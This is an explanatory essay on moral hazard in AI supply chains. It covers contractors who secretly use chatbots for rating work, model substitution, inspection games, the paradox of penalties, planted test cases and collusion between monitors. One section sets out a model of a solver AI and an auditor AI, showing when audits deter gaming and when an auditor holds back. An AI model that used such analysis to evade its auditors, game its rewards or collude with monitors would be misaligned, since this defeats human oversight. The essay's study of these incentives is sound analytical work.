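# Monitoring, penalties and gaming by contractors in AI supply chains

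## The parties in an AI supply chain and what each can see

An AI supply chain is the set of firms, workers and models that supply data, models and outputs to one another. For example, a company that offers a medical chatbot may license the underlying model from a large developer, pay a staffing firm for examples of good answers, and sell the product to hospitals. In each purchase, the seller knows how it did the work, but the buyer sees mostly the finished product. This tempts sellers to take shortcuts that save money and don't show in the product. Buyers respond by checking part of the work and penalizing the shortcuts they find. Economists have long studied this problem between one buyer and one seller, but it is harder in a chain because the party at fault may be three contracts away from the party that notices.

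### Principals, agents and penalties

Economists call the party that orders work the principal and the party that does it the agent. The agent knows more about how the work went. An "AI agent", a program that carries out tasks on its own, can also be an agent in this sense.

Moral hazard is an agent's temptation to save effort or cost because the principal cannot see what it does. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of that year's economics prize, gives the example of car insurance, where drivers with full cover may take less care. The problem arises only under two conditions. First, interests must conflict. If all drivers were equally careful whatever their cover, there would be no problem. Second, the insurer must be unable to observe everything. Otherwise it could pay for true accidents and refuse to pay for reckless ones.

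Gaming means meeting the measured requirement of a task while defeating its purpose. The Academy's example comes from a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they may neglect creativity and independent thinking, which tests measure badly. In data work, someone whose job is to compare two chatbot answers and explain which is better can paste both into another chatbot and submit its response. The form is complete and on time, but it doesn't contain the human opinion the developer paid for.

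Monitoring is anything a principal does to find out how the agent worked, such as regrading a sample or timing each task. It costs money, so a monitor normally checks only a share of the work. A penalty is the loss that follows when a check finds a fault: withheld pay, removal from a project, a refund, the loss of a contract or, where a public authority steps in, a fine. Harsher penalties are not always better. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a result that pay should depend less on measured performance the harder effort is to observe, because luck also affects the measure. The same reasoning applies to penalties, since they also tie what a worker earns to measured performance, and an honest worker flagged by mistake loses as much as a cheat who is caught.

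### The data chain

In the data chain, an AI developer buys training data from a data vendor, a firm that recruits workers to write, rate or label it. Some of those workers hand the task to a chatbot. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes one such chain, in which Brazilian workers fact-checked posts and advertisements for Meta through the vendor Appen. They had to get through 40 posts an hour and earned $3.50 for each hour they completed successfully. Under that pressure, and without adequate guidelines, they often turned to ChatGPT.

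The developer receives a file of labels, ratings or written answers from the vendor. It can see the price, the delivery date and the file, and it can plant questions whose answers it already knows. It cannot see who did the work, what they earned or what the vendor's own checks found. The chain may also include other firms, such as recruiters. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, in International Business Times Australia, reports that a recruiter named Crossing Hurdles has found people to score replies in real ChatGPT conversations. A vendor that discovers gaming in its workforce must either redo the work at its own expense or deliver it anyway, and in either case the developer may never learn about the gaming.

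The developer can reject a delivery, ask for a refund or take its business elsewhere. Vendors probably fear losing the business most. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva) reports that a single client sometimes accounts for between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. When Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, Appen lost the source of about 30% of its revenue, cut costs by $13.5 million and shed at least 100 direct employees. Google gave efficiency, rather than bad work, as its reason. It later left another vendor, Scale AI, reportedly to keep its plans from Meta, which was buying 49% of that firm. The threat of losing a client deters gaming only if honest work protects the vendor from it, and honest work would not have protected Appen or Scale AI in these cases.

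The vendor buys hours or finished tasks from workers. It sees each answer and how long it took, and it can pay other workers to review them, but it cannot see how attentive the worker was. One contractor told the news site 404 Media that they sometimes chose answers at random, according to International Business Times Australia. When there are two answers to choose from, a random choice will match a careful rater's about half the time, and a single mismatch looks like ordinary disagreement. Chatbot use is also hard to prove, although vendors do act on it. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors had lost their places for it.

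Silva notes that workers on crowdwork platforms, which distribute jobs to large pools of people online, get paid only if the client approves the work. Among online platform workers in Europe, a much wider group than data workers, Eurofound found that about a third faced no sanctions for poor performance, more than 40% worked under a system of warnings, and a substantial minority faced immediate termination or suspension.

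Some penalties punish slowness rather than carelessness, because speed is easier to measure than care. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a client that cut the time allowed for each task, after which workers lost their pay for any task that ran over. A chatbot is an obvious way to go faster. Teachers judged by test scores likewise have a reason to neglect what isn't measured.

At the end of the chain, the worker gets text from a chatbot, often for little or nothing. The worker can read the answer but cannot see how the model arrived at it, and checking it properly would use up the time the chatbot saved. There is also little penalty for a bad answer, because the chatbot has no contract with the vendor and the worker can only stop using it.

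### How much of the data trade is visible

The most detailed public list of who supplies whom comes from SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that researches multinational corporations. Silva, writing for SOMO in 2026, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 companies for data work. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The count is a minimum because it is based on media reports, trade union statements and company publications. Crunchbase, a business database, lists almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

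Workers know even less about the buyers. Dias found that job listings commonly omit the final client and identify a project by a short description or a nickname. One project, "Spoofy Doo", paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that imitated security camera footage. Dias could not identify the buyer. Workers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the German development agency GIZ (2026) found that these agreements routinely prevent data workers from reporting harms or seeking recourse.

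Much of this secrecy protects trade secrets and users' privacy, and some of it protects reputations. It also cuts developers off from workers' reports, which are a cheap source of information. A worker who watches colleagues paste tasks into a chatbot is better placed than any auditor to report it, but cannot tell the developer without knowing who the developer is. The worker can tell only the vendor, which has a reason to ignore the report because it may have to redo the work.

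### The output chain

In the output chain, a model developer sells access to a model, and a reseller or application firm builds a product on it. A client buys the product and may pass the results on to its own customers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses over 13,000 public documents to map such relationships among about 9,700 organisations. In its data, the Chinese company ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud service. IBM has built OpenAI's models into the platform it uses to deliver consulting to clients. The paper notes that public documents omit private deals, so the real network must be denser.

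An application firm that pays to use a named model sees the answers, how fast they arrive and the bill, but not the computation. The provider or a reseller can therefore serve a cheaper or altered model while charging for the advertised one, a practice called model substitution. The buyer can seek a refund or leave, but an application built around one model's idiosyncrasies can be costly to move to another (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*). In data work, a few very large buyers can drop almost any seller, whereas the very large firms here are often the sellers, so a small customer's threat to leave has little effect.

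The client of the application firm buys a working product or a finished piece of text. It can judge what appears on the screen, but it usually cannot tell which model produced the text or what instructions that model received. *Position is Power* (2025) examines system prompts, the standing instructions that a firm gives a model before the user types anything. Every organisation in the chain can add its own but sees only what it added, and the combination shapes the answer. A client that gets poor results can ask for its money back or end the contract, but may struggle to show whose instruction caused them.

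If the client then sells the work on, for example as a consultant's report, its customer believes it is buying expert judgement. The customer can read the report and look up its references, but cannot see how much of the text a model wrote or whether anyone checked it. The natural penalties are a refund and the loss of future contracts, and the law may also provide for a fine. The consultant is the customer's agent and the application firm's principal. As principal, it has to check the firm's work, and the customer depends on how well it does so.

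A user may never hear of a risk even when no supplier in the chain is concealing it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, or that the risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact. Moral hazard covers the case where a seller knows of a risk and does not disclose it. If the seller does not know, a penalty can at best give it a reason to look for the risk.

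### Supply chains as graphs

"Chain" is a simplification, since most firms have several suppliers and many customers. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, model the supply chain as a directed graph, which is a set of points, or nodes, joined by arrows. Each node is a model or a dataset, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first was used to make the second. A model's parents are the nodes with arrows straight into it, and its ancestors are all the nodes from which a path of arrows leads to it. In the data chain, a file of ratings is a parent of the model that trains on it, and the chatbot that secretly wrote some of the ratings is a more distant ancestor.

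The graph helps to explain why faults are hard to trace. In the paper's comparison, the components of an AI system blend like soup rather than staying separate like Lego bricks. Two different sets of ancestors, or two different ways of combining them, can yield final models with identical behaviour, so nobody can work backwards from the behaviour to a unique cause. A developer whose new model disappoints cannot tell from the model which vendor's batch was bad. In 1982 Holmström described a similar problem in human teams, where each member is tempted to leave the effort to others when only the joint result is visible.

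A firm also sees only a few steps up the graph. Hopkins and colleagues define hidden interactions as links between ancestors that lie beyond that range. Suppose a developer buys ratings from two vendors and treats agreement between them as a sign of quality. If workers at both vendors consult the same chatbot, the ratings will agree, and the developer will mistake the chatbot's output for two independent human judgments. Several developers can also share one vendor. In data from Cen and colleagues, Scale AI supplies OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, so gaming by its workforce could affect the models of four competitors.

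The supply chain can form a loop when text written by a model enters the dataset used to train its successor. A contractor who uses ChatGPT to rate ChatGPT's answers creates such a loop.

Asking each supplier to report on its own step is an obvious remedy, and Hopkins and colleagues worked out how well it can perform in one setting. Each firm in a line of d models explains how its own model reacts to small changes in the input, with some random error, and combines this with the explanation it received from the firm before it. Write E(top) for the expected squared error of the first firm's explanation and E(end) for that of the last. Then

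E(end) ≤ C^(d−1) × E(top) + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2)),

where C and K are constants. If C is 2 and the line has four models, the bound lets the original error grow eightfold and adds 7K on top. The paper also proves that the bound is tight, so a cleverer proof could not remove the exponential growth. In simulations with small neural networks, the combined explanations drifted further from the true ones as the graph grew deeper and wider.

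The theorem is about explanations of predictions, so applying it to audit reports or quality certificates is an analogy. Still, it assumes that firms report honestly and make random mistakes. Firms with something to hide would slant their reports in their own favour, and there is little reason to expect slanted reports to convey information along the supply chain better than honest ones.

### What penalties might change

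When a buyer at the end of a chain finds a fault, the only party it usually knows to charge is the seller it dealt with. That seller can absorb the loss or try to recover it from its own supplier. Whether passing losses back this way improves the work depends on whether penalties deter gaming, whether they weaken monitoring, and whether either effect changes when the agent is a model.

A penalty deters gaming only by agents who expect to be caught, and an agent can respond by hiding the gaming better. International Business Times Australia reports that reviewers on OpenAI projects have instructions not to tell workers why they suspect AI use, because workers who know the signs can avoid them.

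Penalties may also reduce monitoring. Checks cost money, so a principal that trusts a stiff penalty to keep its agents honest may pay for fewer checks. A firm in the middle of a chain that can pass every penalty down to its supplier also loses less from a fault it misses, so it has less reason to look for faults.

Finally, a model has no wages to withhold. Its developer can give it a lower score during training, which changes how it behaves afterwards, and a customer can switch to a different model, but a company pays any refund or fine. Models can also lengthen the chain without anyone signing a contract. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses the term "recursive diffusion" to describe how accountability keeps shifting without settling on anyone when models train on one another's output or start sub-agents, which are further models that take over part of a task.

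## Theory of one link: how penalties change inspection and gaming

This section considers one link of the chain, a worker who can game a task and a vendor that can check the work. The standard account of how a penalty affects such a worker comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats an offence as an ordinary choice, which people make if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money otherwise. Offenders need not have unusual motives, but their costs and benefits differ from other people's.

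### Becker's deterrence model

Suppose an offence brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is worth f in money. The offender's expected utility is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U converts money into satisfaction. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive. For people who are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average amount of money, the rule is simpler. If a worker gains g by gaming and loses P when an inspection finds it, and the vendor inspects a share m of tasks, gaming pays when g is greater than m × P.

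If handing a task to a chatbot saves a worker 40 cents' worth of time and the penalty is $4, any inspection rate above 10% deters the worker. With a $40 penalty, a rate just above 1% is enough. Because catching people costs money and a fine only transfers it, Becker concluded that an authority facing risk-neutral offenders should make detection very rare and fines very large.

Attitudes to risk complicate this advice. People who dislike risk respond more to a percentage rise in the penalty than to the same percentage rise in the chance of detection, and people who like risk do the opposite. Becker cites estimates for seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, which suggests that those offenders liked risk. A data worker who relies on one platform to pay the rent probably doesn't, so rare but heavy penalties might work better on such workers than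 on those offenders.

Heavy penalties also have practical limits. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe, and a vendor's reviewers could be just as reluctant to end someone's livelihood over one suspicious answer. Limited liability also caps the penalty at what a party's wealth or contract allows. If a vendor can take at most 80 cents from the worker, it has to inspect more than half of all tasks to deter gaming. If it can take at most 30 cents, even inspecting every task won't be enough.

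### The inspection game

Becker's model assumes that offenders face a fixed chance of detection. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, objected that police, unlike the weather, respond to what people do. They have less reason to patrol a road where nobody speeds. Tsebelis called ignoring this response the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island.

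In an inspection game, one party chooses whether to comply and another chooses whether to pay for a check. Let an inspection cost the vendor c, and let b be the loss that the vendor avoids by catching a gamed task before delivery. Measured against honest work without inspection, the payoffs are:

| | Vendor inspects | Vendor doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Worker games | Worker: g − P; vendor: −c | Worker: g; vendor: −b |
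| Worker is honest | Worker: 0; vendor: −c | Worker: 0; vendor: 0 |

Assume that P is larger than g and that b is larger than c. Then no combination of definite choices is stable. If the vendor always inspects, workers stop gaming. The vendor then stops paying for inspections, and workers gain from gaming again.

What remains is a mixed equilibrium, a pair of probabilities at which neither party gains by changing its own. A worker who games gets g − mP on average and an honest worker gets 0. If the first number were higher everyone would game, and if it were lower nobody would, so in equilibrium the two are equal:

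g − mP = 0, so m = g/P.

The same reasoning applies to the vendor. If a share x of tasks is gamed, an inspection saves xb on average and costs c. The vendor is willing to inspect some tasks and skip others only when these are equal:

xb = c, so x = c/b.

Rauhut and Junker (2009) derive the same two formulas for thieves and inspectors in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. The formulas can apply even if nobody chooses at random, because in a large workforce x can be the share of workers who game while the rest are honest.

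Suppose g = 40, P = 400, c = 5 and b = 100, all in cents. The vendor then inspects 40/400 = 10% of tasks, and workers game 5/100 = 5% of all tasks.

### The paradox of penalties

Suppose the vendor doubles the penalty P from 400 to 800. The inspection rate falls to 40/800 = 5%, but the gaming rate is still 5/100, because P doesn't appear in its formula. This is known as the paradox of penalties. The higher penalty reduces gaming at first, but the vendor then catches fewer workers and cuts inspections until gaming is as attractive as it was before. Tsebelis proved that this holds for all games of this form, and that rewarding good behaviour has the same effect as punishing bad behaviour. If the vendor kept the penalty at 400 and paid honest workers a bonus of 20 cents a task that gamers did not receive, the inspection rate would also fall to 5% and the gaming rate would not change.

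Raising the penalty from 400 to 800 doesn't save the vendor any money overall in this example, although Tsebelis thought the top of a hierarchy would still want high penalties because they save on monitoring. With the penalty at 400, the vendor spends 0.5 cents per task on inspections and loses 4.5 cents to gaming it fails to catch. With the penalty at 800, it spends 0.25 cents and loses 4.75. The total is 5 cents both times, because losses from undetected gaming rise by as much as inspection spending falls. The developer that buys the data is slightly worse off with the higher penalty, because more gamed tasks reach it.

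Conversely, changing the monitor's payoffs changes how often workers game. If b rises from 100 to 200, the gaming rate halves to 2.5% and the inspection rate stays at 10%. Cheaper inspections also reduce gaming without changing the inspection rate. Tsebelis therefore advised anyone who wants less rule-breaking to change the monitoring agency's payoffs.

For a data vendor, b depends largely on whether the developer would notice gamed work and act on it. If gaming that the vendor misses costs it only 10 cents a task, workers game half of all tasks in equilibrium. If the loss is less than the 5-cent cost of an inspection, the vendor never inspects and every worker games, however large the penalty in the worker's contract.

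The result also depends on who receives the penalty. The table assumes that P hurts the worker without enriching the vendor, which is roughly true when the penalty is removal from a project. But a vendor that withholds pay keeps the money. If it kept all of P, catching a gamed task would be worth b + P to it, and the gaming rate would be c/(b + P), or 1% in the example. Doubling the penalty would lower the rate to about 0.6%. However, a vendor that profits from finding gaming also has a reason to accuse workers falsely.

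### Does the equilibrium describe real behaviour?

Tsebelis argued that the two sides can reach the same equilibrium without calculating it from each other's payoffs. Each side can know only its own payoffs, or simply shift over time to whatever has worked better. But the second process doesn't always settle at the equilibrium. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), citizens and inspectors copy more successful peers, and in very large populations the rates of crime and inspection keep cycling around the equilibrium. A vendor in this situation would repeatedly see gaming spread when it inspected less and shrink when it inspected more.

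Chance also matters in small populations, where Ishikawa and Fontanari found that high penalties do suppress crime. Large penalties change the shape of the cycles so that random fluctuations are more likely to eliminate crime. Penalties barely larger than the gain from crime also worked well, and crime was most likely to take over at intermediate penalties.

They also studied the case in which inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, which is closest to a data vendor with a few reviewers and thousands of workers. In that case, the size of the penalty no longer mattered. If the level of crime started below the threshold c/b, the inspectors soon stopped inspecting and crime spread to all the citizens. If it started above the threshold, all the inspectors became active and crime died out.

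These endings depend on the model's assumption that people only copy one another, so a behaviour that disappears can never return. That fits data work badly, because a new recruit can think of using a chatbot without having seen anyone else do it, and a manager can order inspections to resume. The study shows that the paradox doesn't always hold, but it is weak evidence that heavy penalties would eliminate gaming at a vendor. Laboratory subjects also depart from the equilibrium. Rauhut and Junker found that higher penalties reduced both theft and inspection in their experiment.

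### Committing to an inspection rate

The paradox fails more decisively when the monitor can commit, that is, fix its inspection rate in advance and keep to it when gaming is rare. Suppose the vendor announces that it will inspect 11% of tasks and everyone believes it. A worker who gamed a task would gain 40 cents but lose 44 on average, so nobody games. The vendor spends 0.55 cents per task, down from the 5 cents it previously lost to inspections and undetected gaming combined.

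With commitment, there is already no gaming, so a higher penalty only lowers the cost of keeping the contractor honest. At a penalty of 800, an inspection rate of 5.5% is enough, and the cost per task drops to 0.275 cents. Becker's advice to raise the penalty and inspect less is sound here because of the commitment.

Tsebelis considered a police force that patrols more often than the equilibrium rate and dismissed the idea, because once the public obeys the law the police will want to relax. A vendor faces the same temptation. When nobody games, each inspection costs the vendor 5 cents and finds nothing, and a manager looking for savings will notice. The disagreement is about whether anything can stop the vendor from giving in. A contract could specify an inspection rate that the developer can verify, or software could draw the sample automatically. A promise that workers and clients cannot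 check is worth much less, since a vendor could inspect 2% of tasks while advertising 11%.

Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, study a principal that writes the inspection probability into the contract along with the pay. The agent can skip a costly safety step. If it does, it loses its pay when an inspection reveals this or when the omission causes visible harm. Write T for the pay, k for the cost of the safety step, m for the inspection probability and a for the chance of visible harm. The agent takes the step if

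T − k ≥ (1 − m)(1 − a)T.

The threat of losing pay acts as a penalty here. If k is 1 and a is 2%, an agent paid 10 needs an inspection probability of about 8%, and an agent paid 20 needs only about 3%. Without inspections, the agent would have to earn at least 50, which is more than the principal can pay if the whole job is worth 40 to it. Inspection is therefore indispensable when harm rarely comes to light otherwise. This is true of most gaming in data work, because it is hard to trace.

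Fallah and Jordan also show that when inspections become more expensive, the best contract has fewer inspections and higher pay. When the safety step itself becomes more expensive, pay rises, but the best inspection rate may rise or fall. If a principal has a limited number of inspections for many agents, it may concentrate them on the agents that are cheap to inspect and not inspect the others at all. So an agent can gain by making itself hard to inspect. A vendor that hides its workforce behind recruiters and non-disclosure agreements may get the same benefit, whatever its reasons for the secrecy.

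### False positives and paid auditors

The analysis so far assumes that an inspection always reveals the truth and that the vendor inspects on its own behalf. Often, though, the monitor is an employee or outside auditor whose behavior depends on how they are paid. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) represents this case with two AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that can send an answer for a thorough review. The payments are training rewards, but the algebra would be the same for people.

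The auditor receives R when a review confirms a bad answer. Each review costs it c, and it pays a further charge e, for a false positive, if the answer turns out to be good. When a share x of answers is bad, a review brings the auditor xR − (1 − x)e − c. Setting this to zero gives the equilibrium gaming rate:

x = (c + e)/(R + e).

The audit rate is still g/P, the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the penalty. With R = 100, c = 5 and no charge for false positives, the gaming rate is 5%, as before. A charge of 20 raises it to 25/120, or about 21%, and a charge of 100 raises it to more than half. The gaming rate rises because an auditor who is charged for false positives audits only when gaming is common enough to make the risk worthwhile. A vendor that wants to protect honest workers by charging auditors for false positives should therefore also raise the reward for correct catches.

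Agarwal and colleagues then allow for mistakes in reviews. Suppose 80% of gamed work and 10% of honest work fails when reviewed. Switching to gaming then raises a worker's chance of failing a review by only 70 percentage points, so the inspection rate that makes gaming unprofitable rises from g/P to g/(0.7 × P), or from 10% to about 14% in the running example. A vendor that uses unreliable software to detect chatbot text therefore has to inspect more work than one with good software, and it also punishes some innocent people.

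Errors also affect the auditor's incentives, because the auditor receives R for every condemnation, right or wrong. With the same 10% rate of wrongful condemnation, c at 5 and e at 20, auditing is profitable once R exceeds 230 even if every worker is honest, because one review in ten still condemns someone. The auditor then inspects everything and gaming stops, but honest workers lose an average of 40 cents per task to wrongful penalties, the same amount gaming would have saved them, and many would presumably quit.

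*How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* identifies conditions under which new incentives for police raise the share of crimes they clear up while crime and false positives both increase. Similarly, a vendor that reports a rising number of dismissals for chatbot use may have better reviewers, more gaming or more mistakes, and the count alone would not show which of these explains the rise.

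Paying an auditor for each detection can also undo the benefit of committing to an inspection rate. An auditor who commits to a rate of 11% deters all gaming, so it earns nothing and still pays for the inspections. At 9%, every worker games and the auditor collects R on each inspection. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* argues that law enforcers who earn money from detections may likewise hold back, because strong deterrence would reduce their revenue. The mirror image of the paradox is therefore a good guide for a monitor that is harmed by undetected gaming, but not for one that earns money from detected gaming and can choose its inspection rate in advance.

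### Who checks the monitor?

A reviewer can also approve everything without checking it, or take a bribe. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposes two ways to pay enforcers so that they gain more by being honest. The first is to pay them more and monitor their performance, so that a dishonest enforcer risks losing a good job. At a data vendor, this would mean paying reviewers well and having someone else check a sample of their decisions, though that person could shirk as well. The second is to give enforcers a share of any compensation the victims receive. A vendor would give reviewers part of what it recovers from gamed work, which has the dangers of paying them by what they catch.

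*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) proposes planting violations to give inspectors a reason to inspect. Suppose Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without looking, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights Bob gets his wage only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count to know which report will earn his wage.

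Rahman works out how large the payments must be. Suppose the monitor values the effort of checking a case at 1, in the same units as the payments, and a share q of cases are planted. The monitor gets 1/q for identifying a planted case and 1/(1 − q) for correctly passing an ordinary one. A monitor who checks every case earns 2 per case on average, or 1 after subtracting the effort. A monitor who always gives the same answer without checking also earns 1, so any larger payments in the same proportion make checking strictly better. The payment for spotting a plant must be at least 10 if one case in ten is planted, and at least 100 if one in a hundred is. Planting fewer cases disrupts less work but requires larger payments, which a small firm may not be able to afford.

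Versions of this scheme are common. Rahman mentions American airport security, which projects images of bombs onto baggage screeners' displays, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where images of known quality test the people who rate images. A data vendor could slip chatbot-written answers into its reviewers' queues, but it would have to grade reviewers only on items whose origin it knew. Under Rahman's exact contract, a monitor who reports an unplanted violation goes unpaid. That does no harm in the model, where workers break the rules only on request, but it would be perverse in a workforce that games on its own initiative.

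Agarwal and colleagues suggest a related safeguard, in which a judge reviews everything the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The random review mainly gives the auditor a reason to flag faults, since a missed fault that the judge finds can cost both the worker and the auditor. If the auditor flags nothing, randomly reviewing 5% of tasks is too little to stop gaming. With the error rates above and a penalty of 400 cents, it costs a gamer on average only 14 cents more than an honest worker, compared with a gain of 40 cents from gaming.

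Collusion threatens all these schemes. Rahman acknowledges that the worker could tell the monitor which cases are planted. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, examines what happens when each monitor answers to another monitor and any two neighbours can make a corrupt deal. A monitor will report a culprit only if the reward at least equals the culprit's penalty plus the monitor's own expected loss from false accusations. Otherwise the culprit can afford to bribe the monitor to stay silent. In the running example, a reviewer would need at least $4 for reporting a worker who faces a $4 penalty, and at least $8 if the penalty doubled.

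The next monitor up needs a still larger reward, because the first now has more to lose. Strulovici proves that if investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing and rewards have any upper limit, monitoring cannot be truthful and free of collusion at every link in such a chain. The proof assumes that monitors have no ethical motives and can always arrange a bribe. Reviewers who don't know whose work they are checking would find a bribe harder to arrange, and some would refuse one anyway.

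## Theory of a chain: what happens when a penalty is passed down

If a vendor passes a developer's fine down to the worker, the worker has another reason to be honest, but the vendor has less reason to inspect. The example below extends the inspection game between a vendor and a worker to show when each effect is stronger. It uses invented numbers and is not a published result.

### A three-party example

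As in the one-link game, a worker saves g by gaming a task and loses P if the vendor finds the gaming on inspection, and each inspection costs the vendor c. The vendor holds back any gamed task it finds. If a gamed task reaches the developer, the developer detects it with a fixed probability q and, if it does, fines the vendor F. The vendor then tries to recover a share s of the fine, the pass-through share, from the worker. The worker can pay at most L, so the vendor recovers T, the smaller of sF and L.

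A worker who games loses P if the vendor inspects. If the vendor doesn't inspect, the worker loses T with probability q. In a mixed equilibrium the expected loss equals the gain:

g = mP + (1 − m)qT, so m = (g − qT)/(P − qT).

A vendor that skips an inspection saves c. If the task turns out to be gamed and the developer notices, the vendor loses the part of the fine that it can't recover, F − T. It is willing to inspect some tasks and skip others when

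c = xq(F − T), so x = c/(q(F − T)).

A larger T therefore lowers the inspection rate m and raises the gaming rate x, as long as the mixed equilibrium exists. Let g = 40, P = 400, c = 5 and F = 2,000, all in cents, and let q = 5%.

| What the vendor recovers | T | Inspection rate m | Gaming rate x | Share of tasks that reach the developer gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10% | 5% | 4.5% |
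| 30% of the fine, from a worker who can pay | 600 | 2.7% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| 50% of the fine, from a worker who can pay | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% or more of the fine, from a worker who can pay at most 300 | 300 | 6.5% | 5.9% | 5.5% |

If no penalty is passed down, a gamed task that the vendor misses costs the vendor $1 on average (5% of $20), and the rates are the same as in the one-link game.

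When the vendor recovers 30% of each fine from the worker, the developer's checks cost a worker who games up to 30 cents on average, so the vendor needs only a few inspections to remove the remaining gain from gaming. The vendor also loses only $14 when the developer catches a gamed task, so gaming has to be more common before the vendor's inspections pay for themselves. As a result, the vendor inspects less, workers game more, and the developer receives more gamed work. The vendor doesn't benefit, because inspections and unrecovered fines together still cost it 5 cents per task.

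As the pass-through share approaches 40%, inspections fall to zero and the gaming rate rises to 8.3%. Above 40%, gaming stops because the developer's checks alone cost a gamer more than the 40 cents that gaming saves. A vendor that raised the share gradually would therefore see gaming increase until the share passed 40%, and then stop.

Few data workers could pay enough to reach that point. The vendor would have to collect more than $8 for a single task, over twice what Meta's Brazilian fact-checkers earned in a successful hour. If the worker can pay at most $3, the vendor recovers $3 whether its contract makes the worker liable for 15% of the fine or all of it. (The penalty P can still be $4, because a worker who loses a place on a project also loses future earnings.) The vendor has to keep inspecting, and gaming is slightly more common than with no pass-through.

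A larger fine reduces gaming in this case because the worker cannot afford to pay more, so the vendor bears the whole increase and still has a reason to inspect. If the developer doubles the fine to $40 and the worker still pays only $3, the gaming rate falls from 5.9% to 2.7%.

The worst combination is a small fine that the vendor can pass on in full. If the fine is $6 and the worker pays all of it, a worker who games saves 40 cents and loses only 30 cents on average. The vendor loses nothing, so it never inspects, and every worker games.

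Mistakes by the developer also weaken the case for passing fines down. If the developer wrongly rejects 1% of honest tasks and the vendor recovers $10 from the worker each time, an honest worker loses 10 cents per task on average. Gaming then adds only 40 cents to the worker's expected loss, which equals what it saves, so even a 50% share barely deters it.

### When the developer also chooses how often to check

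So far the developer has checked at a fixed rate, but in practice it may respond to the fine too, by changing how often it checks. Suppose each check costs the developer 4.5 cents and always reveals any gaming, and that catching a gamed task is worth $1 to the developer regardless of the fine. Checking then pays only if at least 4.5% of delivered tasks are gamed.

If nothing is passed down, the paradox of penalties applies one link up the chain, between the developer and the vendor. When the fine doubles to $40, the vendor at first inspects more and gaming falls. The developer's checks then find too little to cover their cost, so it checks less. In the new equilibrium, q has fallen from 5% to 2.5%, the vendor's expected fine for a missed gamed task is still $1, and workers still game 5% of tasks.

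The same response brings gaming back at a pass-through share of 50%. Once gaming stops, the developer has no reason to keep checking. It settles on a checking rate of 4%, at which a worker expects to lose exactly the 40 cents that gaming saves. Workers game 4.5% of tasks, the vendor never inspects, and the developer receives as much gamed work as it did with no pass-through. A large pass-through share therefore stops gaming only if the developer can commit to its own checks.

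### Parties too poor to pay

The limit L in the example is a case of limited liability. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied parties who can't pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Such people take too little care and enter risky activities they would avoid if they expected to pay for all the damage.

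The size of the problem depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a party pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell proves that parties with very few assets then take no care, and that care increases with assets above some threshold. Under a negligence rule, a party that took due care pays nothing. This gives poorer parties a stronger reason to be careful, because due care removes the liability instead of just making it less likely.

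For example, suppose the owner of a small vendor can cut the chance of a $1 million loss from 20% to 5% through extra effort that the owner values at $100,000. The effort is worthwhile for society because it reduces the expected loss by $150,000. Under strict liability, the effort protects only 15% of the vendor's assets on average, so a risk-neutral owner makes it only if the vendor has more than about $667,000. Under a negligence rule, the effort protects 20%, so the threshold falls to $500,000.

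*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite for care that costs money, with strict liability producing more care than negligence. Most of a data vendor's care costs money, mainly for reviewers' wages, so it isn't clear which rule suits vendors better. In both analyses, the underlying problem is that a penalty deters less well once it exceeds what a party can pay.

In a chain, this happens again at every link. A developer might be able to pay $1 million for a faulty product, its vendor $200,000 and each worker a few dollars. Passing the penalty down moves it closer to the people who did the work, who are also the least able to pay. Vendors with few assets may also offer lower prices, because they don't expect to pay for most of the harm they might cause. A developer that picks the cheapest bid may therefore choose the vendor that a fine deters least.

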